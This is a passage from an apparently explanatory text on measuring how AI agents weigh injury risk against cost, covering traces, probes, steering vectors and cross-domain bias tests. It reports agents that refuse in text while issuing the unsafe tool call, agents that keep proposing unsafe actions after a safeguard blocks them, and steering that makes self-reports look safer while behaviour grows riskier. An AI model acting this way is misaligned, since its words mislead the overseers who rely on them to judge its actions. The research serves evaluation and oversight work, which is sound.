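Comparing traces across many runs can also reveal influences that no single trace would. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job, changing only the name on the résumé. They grouped similar sentences from thousands of traces and measured how much the chance of an interview changed after each kind. The chance fell sharply after the model called a candidate overqualified. The model almost never mentioned ethnicity or gender in its reasoning, but the names changed how often some of the influential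 sentences appeared.

In the pump case, the tester can use the trace to find facts to test, but should also test any fact the trace omits if there is reason to suspect it affected the decision.

### Cautious words and unsafe actions

All of these tests assume that the agent's words are at least consistent with its action. An agent with tools can write "I can't recommend running this pump with a worn seal" and, in the same response, issue the command that keeps the pump running. *Mind the GAP* (2026) defines a refusal in the text combined with a forbidden tool call as a separate kind of failure. Earlier benchmarks scored refusals and harmful actions separately and did not count how often they occurred together. Yu, Carroll and Bentley observed the same pattern repeatedly in several leading models under controlled conditions (*When Saying "No" Is Not Enough*, 2026).

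The size of the gap depends on the model and the setting. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts to compare how five models behaved in chat and when they could call tools. In the worst case, a model went ahead with a tool call for 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. A model's refusal rate in chat was a poor predictor of how safely it used tools. Jaipersaud and Creager also found more harmful choices when the model had to call a tool than when it described its next step.

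An unsafe call after a refusal doesn't prove the refusal was insincere. The model may have learned to refuse from examples of conversations and to call tools from examples of completed tasks, with little training that connected the two. A tester who samples the pump agent's written answers could conclude that it was very careful with people's safety when its commands showed the opposite. She should estimate the exchange rate from the commands and use the text only to come up with possible explanations for them.

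She also needs to record the commands that never took effect. Yu and colleagues found that when a safeguard blocked an unsafe action, the agents could still keep proposing unsafe actions after refusing. If an interlock stops a plant's pump at a high vibration reading, the plant might have an excellent injury record even while the agent keeps ordering the pump to run.

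## Reading and changing internal states

What the pump agent writes may not match what it does, and asking it for a risk estimate may influence its decision. A tester who has the model's weights can also record the numbers the model computes while it reads the work order, look for a risk estimate among them, and change them to see whether the decision changes.

These numbers are the model's activations. For each token, a transformer's layers update a vector that researchers call the residual stream. In Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, this vector has 2,048 numbers. Most methods are based on the assumption that a model represents a quantity such as injury risk as a direction, meaning a fixed weighted combination of these numbers. Any single number is unlikely to represent injury risk on its own.

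### Probes

A probe is a simple model that learns such a combination. For the pump, the tester collects the activations h from many work orders whose injury risk r she knows. She then finds the weights w and constant b that bring

r̂ = w·h + b

as close to r as possible, and checks the result on new work orders. Suppose the probe gives 0.3% for an order with a true risk of 1%, and the agent keeps the pump running. That suggests the agent misjudged the risk, and not that it undervalues injuries.

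However, if every work order in the probe's training data states the risk as a percentage, the probe may have learned only to recognise the digits. The tester can check this by using work orders that describe the danger in words and give no figure.

Even a probe that passes doesn't show that the agent used the estimate. Suppose two numbers in the activations, A and B, both rise with the risk, and the later layers use only A to choose an action. If B is less noisy, the probe will rely almost entirely on B. Its estimates will be good, but raising B by hand will change the probe's output and leave the shutdown rate at 65%. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) gives the same caveat about the "internal beliefs" that its probes read from models playing games.

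### Sparse autoencoders and steering vectors

A probe finds only what the tester has labels for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that looks for meaningful directions without labels. It turns each activation vector x into a longer list of features f, most of them zero, and rebuilds x from that list. Training minimises

‖x − Wf‖² + λ Σⱼ|fⱼ|,

where W holds one direction for each feature. The squared error rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the sum of the features, weighted by λ, pushes most of them to zero. Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, used an autoencoder with 16,384 features for Gemma-2B.

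Researchers name a feature after the text that activates it most. If a feature is active on "hazard", "injury" and "unsafe", an engineer might call it "danger". The name tells her when the feature is active, but not whether it affects shutdowns. To find out, she can add the feature's direction to the activations while the agent decides:

x′ = x + cv,

where v is the direction and c sets the strength. Any direction can serve as v, and researchers then call it a steering vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a common way to build one. The model reads the same question twice, such as whether it prefers $10 now or $100 in a week, with a different answer filled in each time. The average difference between the two sets of activations, over 250 such questions, is the vector.

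Suppose a vector raises the shutdown rate for the worn pump from 65% to 77%. The agent has become more cautious, but it may not place a higher value on avoiding injuries. The vector could have raised the risk coefficient in the fitted rule from 1.2 to 1.8, which would raise the exchange rate from $4 million to $6 million. Or it could have added 0.6 to the constant, which would not change the exchange rate. At a 4% risk and a $160,000 cost, the higher coefficient would give a 92% shutdown rate, while the higher constant would give only 65%. The tester therefore has to rerun the whole grid with the vector applied to tell which changed.

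### A vector built from 3,000 choices

*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) built a steering vector from a model's own choices between gambles. Every gamble could pay $0, $50 or $100, and only the probabilities differed. Gemma-2-9B chose between two gambles at a time, for 3,000 choices. After each choice, the researchers kept the chosen gamble, replaced the other with a new random one, and asked again without showing the model its earlier choices.

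This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that draw samples from an unknown distribution by moving through it step by step. Suppose the model likes gamble X three times as much as gamble Y and chooses between them in that proportion. When it holds X and sees Y, it switches a quarter of the time. When it holds Y and sees X, it switches three-quarters of the time. In the long run the switches in each direction balance, which requires it to hold X three times as often as Y (3 × 1/4 = 1 × 3/4). The time it spends holding a gamble therefore measures how much it likes that gamble. In general, if π(z) is its liking for gamble z, it accepts a new gamble z′ with probability

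π(z′)/(π(z) + π(z′)).

Smoothing the 3,000 choices gives a preference map, drawn as a triangle whose corners represent guaranteed amounts of $0, $50 and $100. The map is accurate only to the extent that the model's choices follow this formula.

The researchers then asked the model to say in one word how much each gamble appealed to it, and recorded its activations. They used Lasso regression to predict a gamble's height on the map, yᵢ, from its activations hᵢ. In essence, Lasso chooses w and b to minimise

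Σᵢ(yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ Σⱼ|wⱼ|.

The penalty sets many of the weights to zero. The steering vector is the full set of weights, scaled to length one. It may capture more than an attitude to risk, since a gamble can rank high on the map because it pays well on average. Adding the vector might therefore make gambles more attractive to the model without making it more tolerant of risk.

Zhu and colleagues compared this vector with two others. They built one by subtracting the activations for words like "safety" and "guarantee" from those for words like "danger" and "gamble". They built the other by running the same regression on certainty equivalents, which the model gave as the most it would pay to play each gamble. They tested the vectors on four choices, such as an 80% chance of $4,000 against a sure $3,000. The vector built from words had little effect. Adding either regression vector made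 the model choose the risky option more often, and subtracting it made the model do so less often.

This test was generous because the researchers picked the best layer for each vector by its effect on the same four choices. The best layers were 39 and 41 of the model's 42, close enough to the output that a vector could favour the letter "A" or "B" directly. The researchers randomised the order of the gambles when they built the preference map, but they don't mention doing so for this test.

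The vectors also affected how Gemma rated 150 everyday risks, such as bungee jumping, betting on horses and cheating in an exam, on a scale from 1 to 7. The choice-based vector changed the ratings most, but only slightly more than the certainty-equivalent vector when the researchers steered towards risk. When they steered towards caution, the word vector changed the ratings more than the certainty-equivalent vector did. This contradicts the paper's summary, in which both regression vectors consistently outperform the others.

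When Gemma completed sentences about the same risks, steering it towards risk made it describe stealing a cable connection as "a slightly more minor offense" than other thefts. Steering it towards caution made it use words such as "wrong" more often. The vector evidently changed how dangerous and how wrong the model judged actions to be, as well as its choices. A similar vector could make the pump agent choose shutdown more often by raising its estimate of the risk, the weight it gives to an injury, or its disapproval of running a faulty machine.

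The vectors from choices and from certainty equivalents should agree if both capture the model's risk preference. Their correlation was 0.64 at layer 41 but −0.63 at layer 1. The smaller Gemma-2-2B always chose the risky option in the four test choices. No vector noticeably changed these choices, though the model's ratings did change.

### Language models at the slot machine

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a signal that predicts a risky decision also controls it. They first gave six language models $100 each to play a slot machine. A bet won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake when it won, so every dollar bet lost 10 cents on average, and the best decision was to stop immediately.

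With a fixed $10 stake, the models went bankrupt in 0 to 3% of games. When they could choose any stake from $5 to $100, they went bankrupt in 5 to 72%. Larger bets could explain much of this increase, so the researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B under rules that added one freedom at a time.

| Betting rule | Bankrupt | Average stake | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed stake of $70 | 2% | $67.80 | 1.0 |
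| Model picks a stake once, up to $70 | 5% | $36.60 | 1.9 |
| Model picks a stake every round, up to $70 | 85% | $30.90 | 15.9 |
| Model picks a stake every round, up to $100 | 80% | $31.10 | 15.1 |

The model went bankrupt most often under the rules where it bet least per round, because it kept playing after it lost. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the freedom to choose again after a loss. The difference may also arise partly because a fixed $70 stake makes it easier to decide to stop, since one loss leaves $30 and the next bet risks all of it. Telling Llama that the game loses money on average, and that stopping at once is best, narrowed the gap between fixed and free stakes from 76 percentage points to 40. In another task, where the models chose among losing investments, telling them to set their own target raised the bankruptcy rate across the six models from about 19% to 36%.

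### Predicting the bet from activations

The researchers then recorded the activations of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B at each decision in the slot machine, the investment task and a roulette-like "mystery wheel". They tried to predict what share of its balance the model would bet, how much that share would rise after a loss, and whether the model would bet at least half its balance. A shrinking balance raises the share on its own, so they first removed whatever the balance and the round number could predict. They predicted the remaining variation from 200 sparse-autoencoder features and scored the predictions on games they hadn't used for fitting.

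| Model and task | Share of balance bet | Rise after a loss | Bet of half or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, slot machine | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Gemma, investments | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gemma, mystery wheel | 0.07 | 0.11 | −0.02 |
| Llama, slot machine | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Llama, investments | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| Llama, mystery wheel | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

The figures are R² values, the share of the variation that the prediction explains. Twelve of the 18 lie between 0.05 and 0.31, and all but one are higher than those from shuffled data. The signals are real but weak, since at an R² of 0.17 the typical error is only 9% smaller than the error from always guessing the average.

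A monitor would be useful only if it added information that the game log lacks. For Gemma's slot machine, the log alone gave an R² of 0.14, the features alone 0.17, and the two together 0.20. With a more detailed log, adding the features raised R² by 0.002 to 0.044, depending on the data split.

The rules for predicting bets did not transfer between tasks. A rule fitted to the slot machine did worse on the mystery wheel than guessing the average. A coarser rule, which only separated games that ended in bankruptcy from games the model chose to leave, did transfer between Gemma's tasks. Given one game of each kind, it ranked them correctly 75 to 92% of the time. But it may have been detecting a low balance, since a model nearing bankruptcy has little money left. Once the researchers removed the effect of the balance, the signal common to Gemma's three tasks was no better than a random direction.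 A plant that had trained a danger probe on pumps would need to test it on boilers before using it there.

### Changing the bet

Lee and colleagues next built a direction from the models' betting. They scored each bet by how large it was for that balance and round. Then they subtracted the average activations in the most cautious quarter of rounds from those in the boldest quarter. They added the resulting direction to six consecutive layers at various strengths. In a separate test they removed it,

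h ← h − (h·u)u,

where u is the direction scaled to length one. Adding a direction shows whether it can change the bet, and removing it shows whether the model's usual bets depend on it. The researchers ran both tests on the direction behind their predictions as well, and compared the effects of adding directions with those of random ones of the same size.

| Effect on the share of balance bet | Direction built from bold and cautious bets | Direction that predicts the bet |
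|---|---|---|
| Gemma, per unit added | +0.046 | +0.008 |
| Gemma, after removal | −0.037 | −0.003 |
| Llama, after removal | −0.052 | −0.019 (consistent with chance) |

Removing the direction built from bets cut Gemma's average bet from 6.6% of its balance to 2.8%, and Llama's from 21% to 16%. Adding it at the highest strength raised both models' bets more than adding random directions did, though the Llama comparison used only five random directions. The direction that predicted the bet had no clear effect in either test. A risk monitor could therefore work even if adjusting the signal it reads doesn't change the agent's decisions.

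The paper concludes that the direction that predicts risk differs from the one that controls it. An appendix supports the narrower conclusion that a direction that predicts risk doesn't necessarily control the action, and that whether it does can depend on how researchers fit it. When the researchers fitted the same prediction to the raw activations instead of the sparse features, adding the resulting direction raised the bet from 3% of the balance to 21% over the range of strengths they tested. They didn't compare this with random directions, but the result suggests that the earlier direction failed to change the bet because it was fitted to sparse features.

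Where the researchers intervene in the model also matters. Gemma bet 5% of its balance without an instruction to set a goal and 22% with one. When the researchers copied the output of layer 22 from runs with the instruction into runs without it, bets stayed at 7 to 8%. Finding no effect at one layer is therefore only weak evidence that a signal doesn't affect behavior. The researchers used six layers for their main test.

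On Gemma, the researchers tested whether directions built in one task changed behaviour in the same task or another. Behaviour changed as predicted in seven of ten combinations, one short of the pass mark they had set in advance. All three failures involved the mystery wheel, which the model already spun 82% of the time. On Llama, the directions built from the investment task and the wheel pushed behaviour in those tasks the opposite way from what was predicted.

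### Changing reports without changing behaviour

A vector that makes an agent talk more cautiously may not change how it acts. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) built risk directions in nine ways for four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They tested each on a card-turning game and a balloon-inflating game, where going further can win more but makes losing more likely. They also gave the models two questionnaires, one on personality and one on willingness to take risks.

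| Source of the direction | Clear effect on the games | Clear effect on the questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 tests | Weak and inconsistent |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |
| Descriptions of risk-taking people or broad personalities | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |

The instructions seem to affect both, but they included phrases such as "Flip as many cards as possible". After the researchers removed quantity cues and other superficial features from the directions derived from these instructions, 32% of the effect on behaviour remained. Directions derived from the model's own choices kept 74%, but had only 7% of their usual effect in the other game. A direction can therefore control behaviour in a risky game without representing risk in general. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026)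 reports that the effects of 36 vectors also dropped when the models wrote summaries or emails.

Kocielnik and colleagues also combined a direction that changed behaviour with one that changed the questionnaire answers. By reversing one, they made reported and actual risk-taking move in opposite directions in 69 to 89% of attempts, depending on the model. An engineer who steered the pump agent and then checked it with a questionnaire could therefore make it more reckless while believing she had made it safer.

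### Steering agents in a strategic game

Chojnacki started from named features instead of the model's choices. His agents played the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do fairly well if they cooperate, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets the most and leaves the other with nothing. He gave Gemma-2B all 64 possible histories of three rounds, added or subtracted a feature, and recorded the model's probability of defecting in the fourth.

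A feature active on the word "sacrifice" had a large effect. The model defected 22% of the time with the feature added and 69% with it subtracted. For the "trust" feature, which sounds more relevant to the game, the rates were 47% and 50%. On Llama-3-8B, the rates for a "good faith" feature were 47% and 75%. According to the paper's abstract, this feature lowers defection by 28 percentage points, but that is the gap between adding and subtracting it. The model defected about 70% of the time without steering, so adding the feature lowered defection by about 23 points.

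Some of these effects may have little to do with the features' names. Chojnacki tested 2,339 features on Gemma-2B, so a few with fitting names could have large effects by coincidence. The prompt called cooperation "green" and defection "blue", and the features for those two colours also changed the model's choices a great deal. Swapping the colours would show whether "sacrifice" favours cooperation or just the word "green". The game is also an imperfect model of safety, since it is cooperating that exposes the player to a loss.

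### Larger models

The studies of gambling, risk-taking and the prisoner's dilemma examined the internal states of models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in models with up to 32 billion parameters, though it studied the value of actions, which corresponds to the Q-value in reinforcement learning, and not risk itself. The models crossed a small grid with hidden obstacles and shopped on a simulated website, and probes identified from their activations which available action was better.

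In the grid, the probe identified the best move while the model preferred a worse one in 34 to 58% of situations. The reverse happened in less than 2%. In the shop, the figures were 40 to 44% and 8 to 13%. The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on the right answers. Still, it found them with a simple weighted combination of the model's activations, so the information was available there and the model often failed to act on it.

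Adding the probe's direction had limited and inconsistent effects, as in the gambling study. Luo and colleagues then recorded how the activations changed when the values of the actions changed, for example when a cell on the same map was blocked instead of free. Directions learned from these changes affected choices more reliably, especially in later layers. They raised the 32-billion-parameter model's shopping score from 0.358 to 0.452 out of 1 by using the probe to decide when to steer and the new directions to steer. For the pump, a tester could learn a direction from matched work orders, one stating a 0.1% risk and the other a 4% risk.

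### From steering to an explanation

A large enough change to an agent's activations might make it shut down any pump, whatever its usual reasons. Zhu and colleagues multiplied a vector of length one by up to 900 but don't report how large the model's activations normally are, so it's hard to tell how unnatural the resulting states were. At their strongest setting, Lee and colleagues added a vector 9% of the typical size of the activations at each of six layers. Strong settings produced more replies that they couldn't read as a bet.

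An engineer trying to explain one shutdown can make a smaller change by copying a value from another run. The pump agent shuts down in 65% of runs when the stated risk is 1% and in 38% when it is 0.1%. She reruns the 0.1% order with the activations along the risk direction set to their level in the 1% order. If the shutdown rate rises to 60%, that direction accounts for most of the effect of the stated risk. If the rate stays at 38%, the risk probably affects the decision by some other route, or at layers she didn't change.

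She would still not know how the model worked out the danger from the work order or compared it with the $20,000. None of these steering studies traced that calculation from start to finish. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) takes a step towards this for decisions about pain and pleasure. It finds where a model represents their intensity, then tests where changing the activations alters the model's choice. For the most capable models, usually only the developers can check whether any of these results hold.

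## Finding biases that belong to one domain

The pump agent's exchange rate of $4 million per expected injury comes from work orders about pumps. Suppose its owner uses the same language model to look after equipment in a clinic and in a delivery company's warehouse. A tester runs a similar grid of risks and costs in each place and gets $9 million per expected injury in the clinic and $1 million in the warehouse. To remove a 1% risk of injury, the agent will spend up to $90,000 in the clinic, $40,000 at the plant and $10,000 in the warehouse.

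An agent may have a domain-specific bias, meaning that it weighs the same risk and cost differently in different fields when the stakes don't justify the difference. To find out, the tester writes matched cases for each field, estimates the agent's exchange rate between risk and cost from each set, and checks that the differences aren't due to chance. She then looks for the cause, fixes it and tests again.

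### Which differences are fair

An agent can reasonably treat risk differently in some fields than in others. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) gives the example of choosing between a sure 4 and an even chance of 0 or 10. If the units are dollars, the gamble is worth 5 on average, so taking it makes sense. If they are doses of a life-saving drug and four patients need one dose each, the sure option saves all four, while the gamble saves four or none, an average of two, because the six spare doses help nobody. Legal limits on risk-taking, as in finance and medicine, can also justify different choices.

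Human habit is a weaker justification for a bias in one domain. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) cites an experiment by Hermanns and Kokot in which people in seven European countries were more risk-averse in health scenarios than in equivalent scenarios about a bomb. A model trained on human writing could easily pick up the same habit. A clinic might want the extra caution, but its managers should make that decision.

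Before running any tests, the tester should therefore list the facts that would justify a different rate. These could include how bad the injury is, how many people are at risk, whether they agreed to the risk, who pays for the precaution and what the law requires. She then makes those facts the same in every field.

She can also test a proposed justification by adding it in one domain and removing it from the other. If the agent is more careful in the clinic because of a legal duty, adding that duty to the pump's work order should raise the rate at the plant, and stating that the duty doesn't apply should lower the rate in the clinic. If neither rate changes, the duty doesn't explain why the agent is more careful in the clinic.

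### Writing matched cases

At the plant, the faulty machine is a pump with a worn seal. In the clinic it could be a steriliser with a worn door seal, and in the warehouse a loading lift with a worn bearing. Each can cause one worker a burn or a fracture that heals in six weeks. The tester uses the risks and costs from the pump grid in all three settings.

The cases can easily fail to match. If stopping the steriliser delays operations, the stated $20,000 leaves out a harm to patients, and the agent would be right to count it. To avoid this, the case could say that another hospital will sterilise the instruments on time for $20,000. Someone who works in the field should read the cases, because a tester who knows pumps may not notice such a problem in a clinic.

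One case per field is too few, because a model's answer may depend on details other than the field. In *Cash or Comfort?*, some models' prices changed by large multiples when the language or the type of appointment changed. With a single clinic case, we therefore can't separate the effect of medicine from the effect of the case's wording. Ten scenarios per field are a reasonable start. ManagerBench's scenarios span several fields, but they can't be used to compare fields because the same percentage benefit means different things in each.

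*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) uses a different kind of matching, keeping the outcomes the same and changing only the setting in which the model works. Its 50 outcomes include gains and losses of money in tenfold steps, as well as deaths prevented in seven regions of the world. In each of five deployment contexts, the model compares every outcome with every other, which shows how much money each outcome is worth to it in that context. Fifty outcomes make 1,225 pairs per context, whereas the 510 outcomes in an earlier study would have required about 13 million answers per model. However, choosing between abstract outcomes is further from an agent's daily work than deciding whether to stop a lift.

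*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) reports an experiment that used matched cases. Eight language models received ten predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, then bet $100 on either the expert or the algorithm. In half the trials, the expert had been right 90% of the time and the algorithm 50%. In the other half, these rates were swapped. An unbiased model would have bet on each equally often.

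The models bet on the algorithm 70% of the time when the task was to predict students' performance, but only 53% of the time when it was to diagnose heart disease. The track records were equally good in both tasks, so the difference came from the subject. This difference may not be a bias, since a model might have good reason to expect more of cardiologists than ten predictions can show. When Bo and colleagues asked the models directly, all of them gave human experts higher trust ratings on average, so a questionnaire would have indicated the opposite of the general preference in their bets. These results come from models available in mid-2024.

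### Testing the differences

Ten scenarios in a field give ten exchange rates. It is best to compare their logarithms, because a rate of $8 million is as far above $4 million, in proportion, as $2 million is below it. For two fields, the test statistic is

t = (m₁ − m₂)/√(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where m is the average of ln R over a field's scenarios, s is the standard deviation and n the number of scenarios.

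Suppose s is 0.5 in every field, so a typical scenario's rate is within a factor of about 1.6 of the middle for its field. The clinic and the plant differ by ln 9 − ln 4 = 0.81, with a standard error of 0.22, which gives t = 3.6. If the two fields were the same, a difference this large would arise by chance about 0.2% of the time. For logistics and the plant, t is 6.2, which would arise by chance far less often.

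Three fields make three pairs, and each extra pair adds another chance of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 1.7% here, and all three differences are still significant. Eleven fields would make 55 pairs. At the 5% threshold, about three of them would look different by chance even if the agent treated every field alike. The corrected threshold would be 0.09%, and the difference between the clinic and the plant would no longer be significant. If the tester had planned from the start to compare each field only with the plant, she would have ten comparisons and a threshold of 0.5%, and that difference would be significant.

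*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) adds two checks. One is a noise floor, which is how much a model's answers differ when it gets the same prompt again. For the pump, the tester could split the runs into two halves and estimate a rate from each. If the halves often differ by a factor of 1.5, a gap of that size between two fields is weak evidence of a real difference.

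The other check is a permutation test. If every clinic scenario has a matching scenario at the plant, the tester swaps the labels "clinic" and "plant" within randomly chosen pairs and recalculates the average difference. She repeats this many times and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. The test does not require the rates to follow a bell curve, which ten scenarios are too few to confirm.

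### Perceiving or weighing

If a difference passes these tests, the tester still has to find its cause. In separate sessions, the tester asks the agent how many workers out of 1,000 would be hurt under the conditions in each case. If every case states a 1% risk, and the agent answers 10 for the plant and the warehouse but 20 for the clinic, it is reading the clinic's 1% as 2%.

| | Plant | Clinic | Logistics |
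|---|---|---|---|
| Most it will pay to remove a stated 1% risk | $40,000 | $90,000 | $10,000 |
| Rate per stated injury | $4 million | $9 million | $1 million |
| How it reads a stated 1% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Rate per perceived injury | $4 million | $4.5 million | $1 million |

In the clinic, the agent pays $90,000 to remove what it perceives as a 2% risk, or $4.5 million per perceived injury ($90,000/0.02). That is close to its rate at the plant. Measured in logarithms, the misreading accounts for 85% of the gap between the two fields (ln 2/ln 2.25), and the rest is small enough to be chance. The agent's error in the clinic is therefore mostly in how it perceives the risk. In logistics, it reads the risk correctly but still pays a quarter as much to remove it, so its error there is in how it weighs risk against cost.

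This calculation assumes that the agent doubles every stated risk in the clinic. If it instead added one percentage point to each risk, it would still read 1% as 2%, but each extra point of stated risk would raise the perceived risk by only one point. The agent would then stop the steriliser more often, but its exchange rate would not change, so the misreading could not explain the $9 million. To distinguish the two misreadings, the tester should ask about several risks, such as 0.1%, 1% and 4%.

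Doubling a stated risk might be sensible if clinics tend to under-report injuries. Researchers could rule out this explanation by attributing the figure in every case to the same source, such as an inspection by the manufacturer.

The answers are also self-reports, which may not match what the agent uses when it decides. A probe of its activations could give a second estimate, but the tester would have to validate it in each field, since readouts from one gambling task often failed in another. If the agent reasons in writing, the tester could also edit its sentence about the risk and see whether its choice changes.

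A tester can also look for the cause by removing the field from the cases. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* includes a condition that removes all natural language and gives five models only the mathematics of the decision. A tester could do the same with "1% chance of loss A, or certain loss B", after setting a value for each loss. If the agent then treats all three sets of cases alike, the wording of the scenarios caused the difference. She can add the words back a few at a time, starting with the job title and the name of the machine, to find the ones that matter.

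### Do risk attitudes carry over between tasks?

Sun and colleagues argue that most of the models they tested have nearly the same attitude to risk in every field. If they are right, there is little need to test each field separately. Each of the six models completed 100 trials of the drone, triage and investment tasks, and 100 people took part for comparison.

The drone has to cross a grid with walls. In triage, the model assigns one of five levels of urgency, and in the investment task it divides money among assets with low, medium and high volatility. Risk attitude is again the area under the fitted curve,

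∫₀¹ E(x) dx,

where E(x) is the expected decision at rated danger x, from 1 for most cautious to 5 for boldest. This is the model's average boldness over the whole range of danger. A model that always chose category 2 would score 2. One that moved steadily from 5 at no danger to 1 at extreme danger would score 3.

The models' ranks were as follows, with 1 for the most cautious:

| Model | Triage | Investment | Drone |
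|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3 Max | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Five models kept the same order in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the boldest with drones and the most cautious in the other two. Sun and colleagues measure the agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). Leaving out Grok 4, they report W = 1.00 with p = 0.017.

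The statistic for all six models can be worked out from the ranks. For m tasks and n models,

W = 12S/(m²(n³ − n)),

where S is the sum of squared differences between each model's total rank and the average total. The totals are 8, 5, 8, 11, 14 and 17, so S is 97.5 and W is 12 × 97.5/(9 × 210) = 0.62. The corresponding p-value is about 0.10, which is above the usual threshold.

Excluding a model after seeing its ranks makes the reported p-value hard to interpret, but the agreement among the other five is probably not due to chance. If the rankings were random, a particular set of five models would come out in the same order in all three tasks once in 14,400 times (1/120²). The researchers could have dropped any of the six models, so the chance of finding at least one such set is at most 6 in 14,400, or about 0.04%.

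It is less certain that an operator who measures a model's attitude in one domain can expect it to hold in others. One of the six models, Grok 4, reversed its position. If the six were a random sample of models, the 95% interval for the share that reverse would run from less than 1% to 64%. An operator can't tell in advance whether a new model will do the same.

Stable ranks also don't rule out domain-specific biases, because ranks only compare models with one another. If every model valued an injury nine times as highly in a clinic as in a warehouse, the ranking would be the same in both places and W would be 1. The scores themselves aren't comparable across tasks, because "category 3" is a level of urgency in triage and a cluster of portfolios in investment, and nobody matched the stakes across the two.

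The drone task may not measure caution well. Its score compares how often the agent moves up or down with how often it moves right, towards the goal, while the wind is blowing. But the wind pushes the drone left or right, so moving up or down doesn't counter it. An agent with many vertical moves may be going around walls, so Grok 4's position is weak evidence of boldness. The investment task may also be flawed, because its published settings list one expected return and no separate figures for the three assets. If that return applies to all three, a cautious investor gives up almost no return by choosing safer assets.

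The models' attitudes covered a narrower range than people's, which Sun and colleagues attribute to training on averaged human feedback. Sample size would explain some of the difference, since six draws from a bell curve span only about half the range of 100 draws. The models' order by slope, which measures how strongly decisions respond to danger, also changed across tasks, even among the stable models. A model that is cautious overall may therefore respond strongly to rising danger in one field and weakly in another.

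### Correlated risks in a trading agent

Some biases arise because a field has a kind of risk that the agent handles badly. In finance, one such risk is correlation, the tendency of investments to rise and fall together. If an agent puts a share w of its money into each of two stocks with volatility σ and correlation ρ, the volatility of the combined holding is

wσ√(2(1 + ρ)).

This is 1.41wσ with no correlation and 2.00wσ with a correlation of 0.994, almost the same as putting the whole amount into one stock.

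*Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026), a single-author preprint, had GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro choose among 51 American stocks every hour for 40 trading hours. GPT-5.5 repeatedly set large targets for both classes of Alphabet shares, whose returns had a correlation of 0.994. In two of those hours, the targets totaled 160% of the portfolio, and a separate risk program cut them to less than 10%. Gemini made similar choices with smaller targets. The models mostly justified their choices by citing each stock's recent rise and rarely mentioned diversification.

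These examples show that the models sometimes ignored correlation, but they don't establish that it had no effect on their decisions. GPT-5.5 might have set equally large targets for pairs of unrelated stocks, in which case its problem would be a general tendency to take big positions. Xue also points out that the risk program intervened 2,924 times with GPT-5.5 and 1,200 times with Gemini, but only 357 times with a standard optimiser that takes correlation into account. However, it intervened 2,040 times with a simple buy-and-hold portfolio of every stock, so these counts don't isolate the effect of correlation.

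A matched test would give the agent the same forecasts for two stocks and change only their correlation. A similar pair of cases at the plant would show whether the problem is confined to finance. Suppose two backup pumps each have a 1% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both is 0.01%. If they fail only when their shared power supply does, the chance is 1%. An agent that notices the shared power supply but ignores the correlation between the stocks has a bias specific to finance.

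Xue also examined whether cautious language goes with cautious decisions. Five models made 52 weekly decisions about an American stock index, Bitcoin and Ether. In one condition, they received accurate reports of how the risk program had changed their earlier orders; in another, they received reports in the same format with false figures; and in a third, they received no reports. Xue concluded that false reports can make a model sound aware of risk while its decisions stop tracking the real limits. The table shows the average gap, late in the run, between the positions a model requested and those the program allowed.

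| Model | Accurate reports | False reports | No reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| GLM-5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Accurate reports greatly reduced the gap for Gemini and somewhat reduced it for GPT-5.5 and Claude, while false reports did little to reduce it for GPT-5.5 or Claude. Kimi did slightly worse with accurate reports than with false ones. Each figure comes from a single run, and Xue reached the models through Poe, an intermediary service that may have affected their answers. The gap measures only decisions, so it can't show how cautious the models sounded. These results are only preliminary evidence for the plausible idea that a trading agent can learn the vocabulary of risk without the behaviour.

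### Travellers with assigned attitudes

Transport researchers have looked for known human biases in language models. According to prospect theory, people tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose, and they weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. In *Reproducing human biases in route choice using large language models*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 play 3,000 travellers, each choosing between a steady route and a more variable one with the same average time. Between 63 and 68% took the steady route when both routes always met the deadline, but only 25 to 48% did when both could be late.

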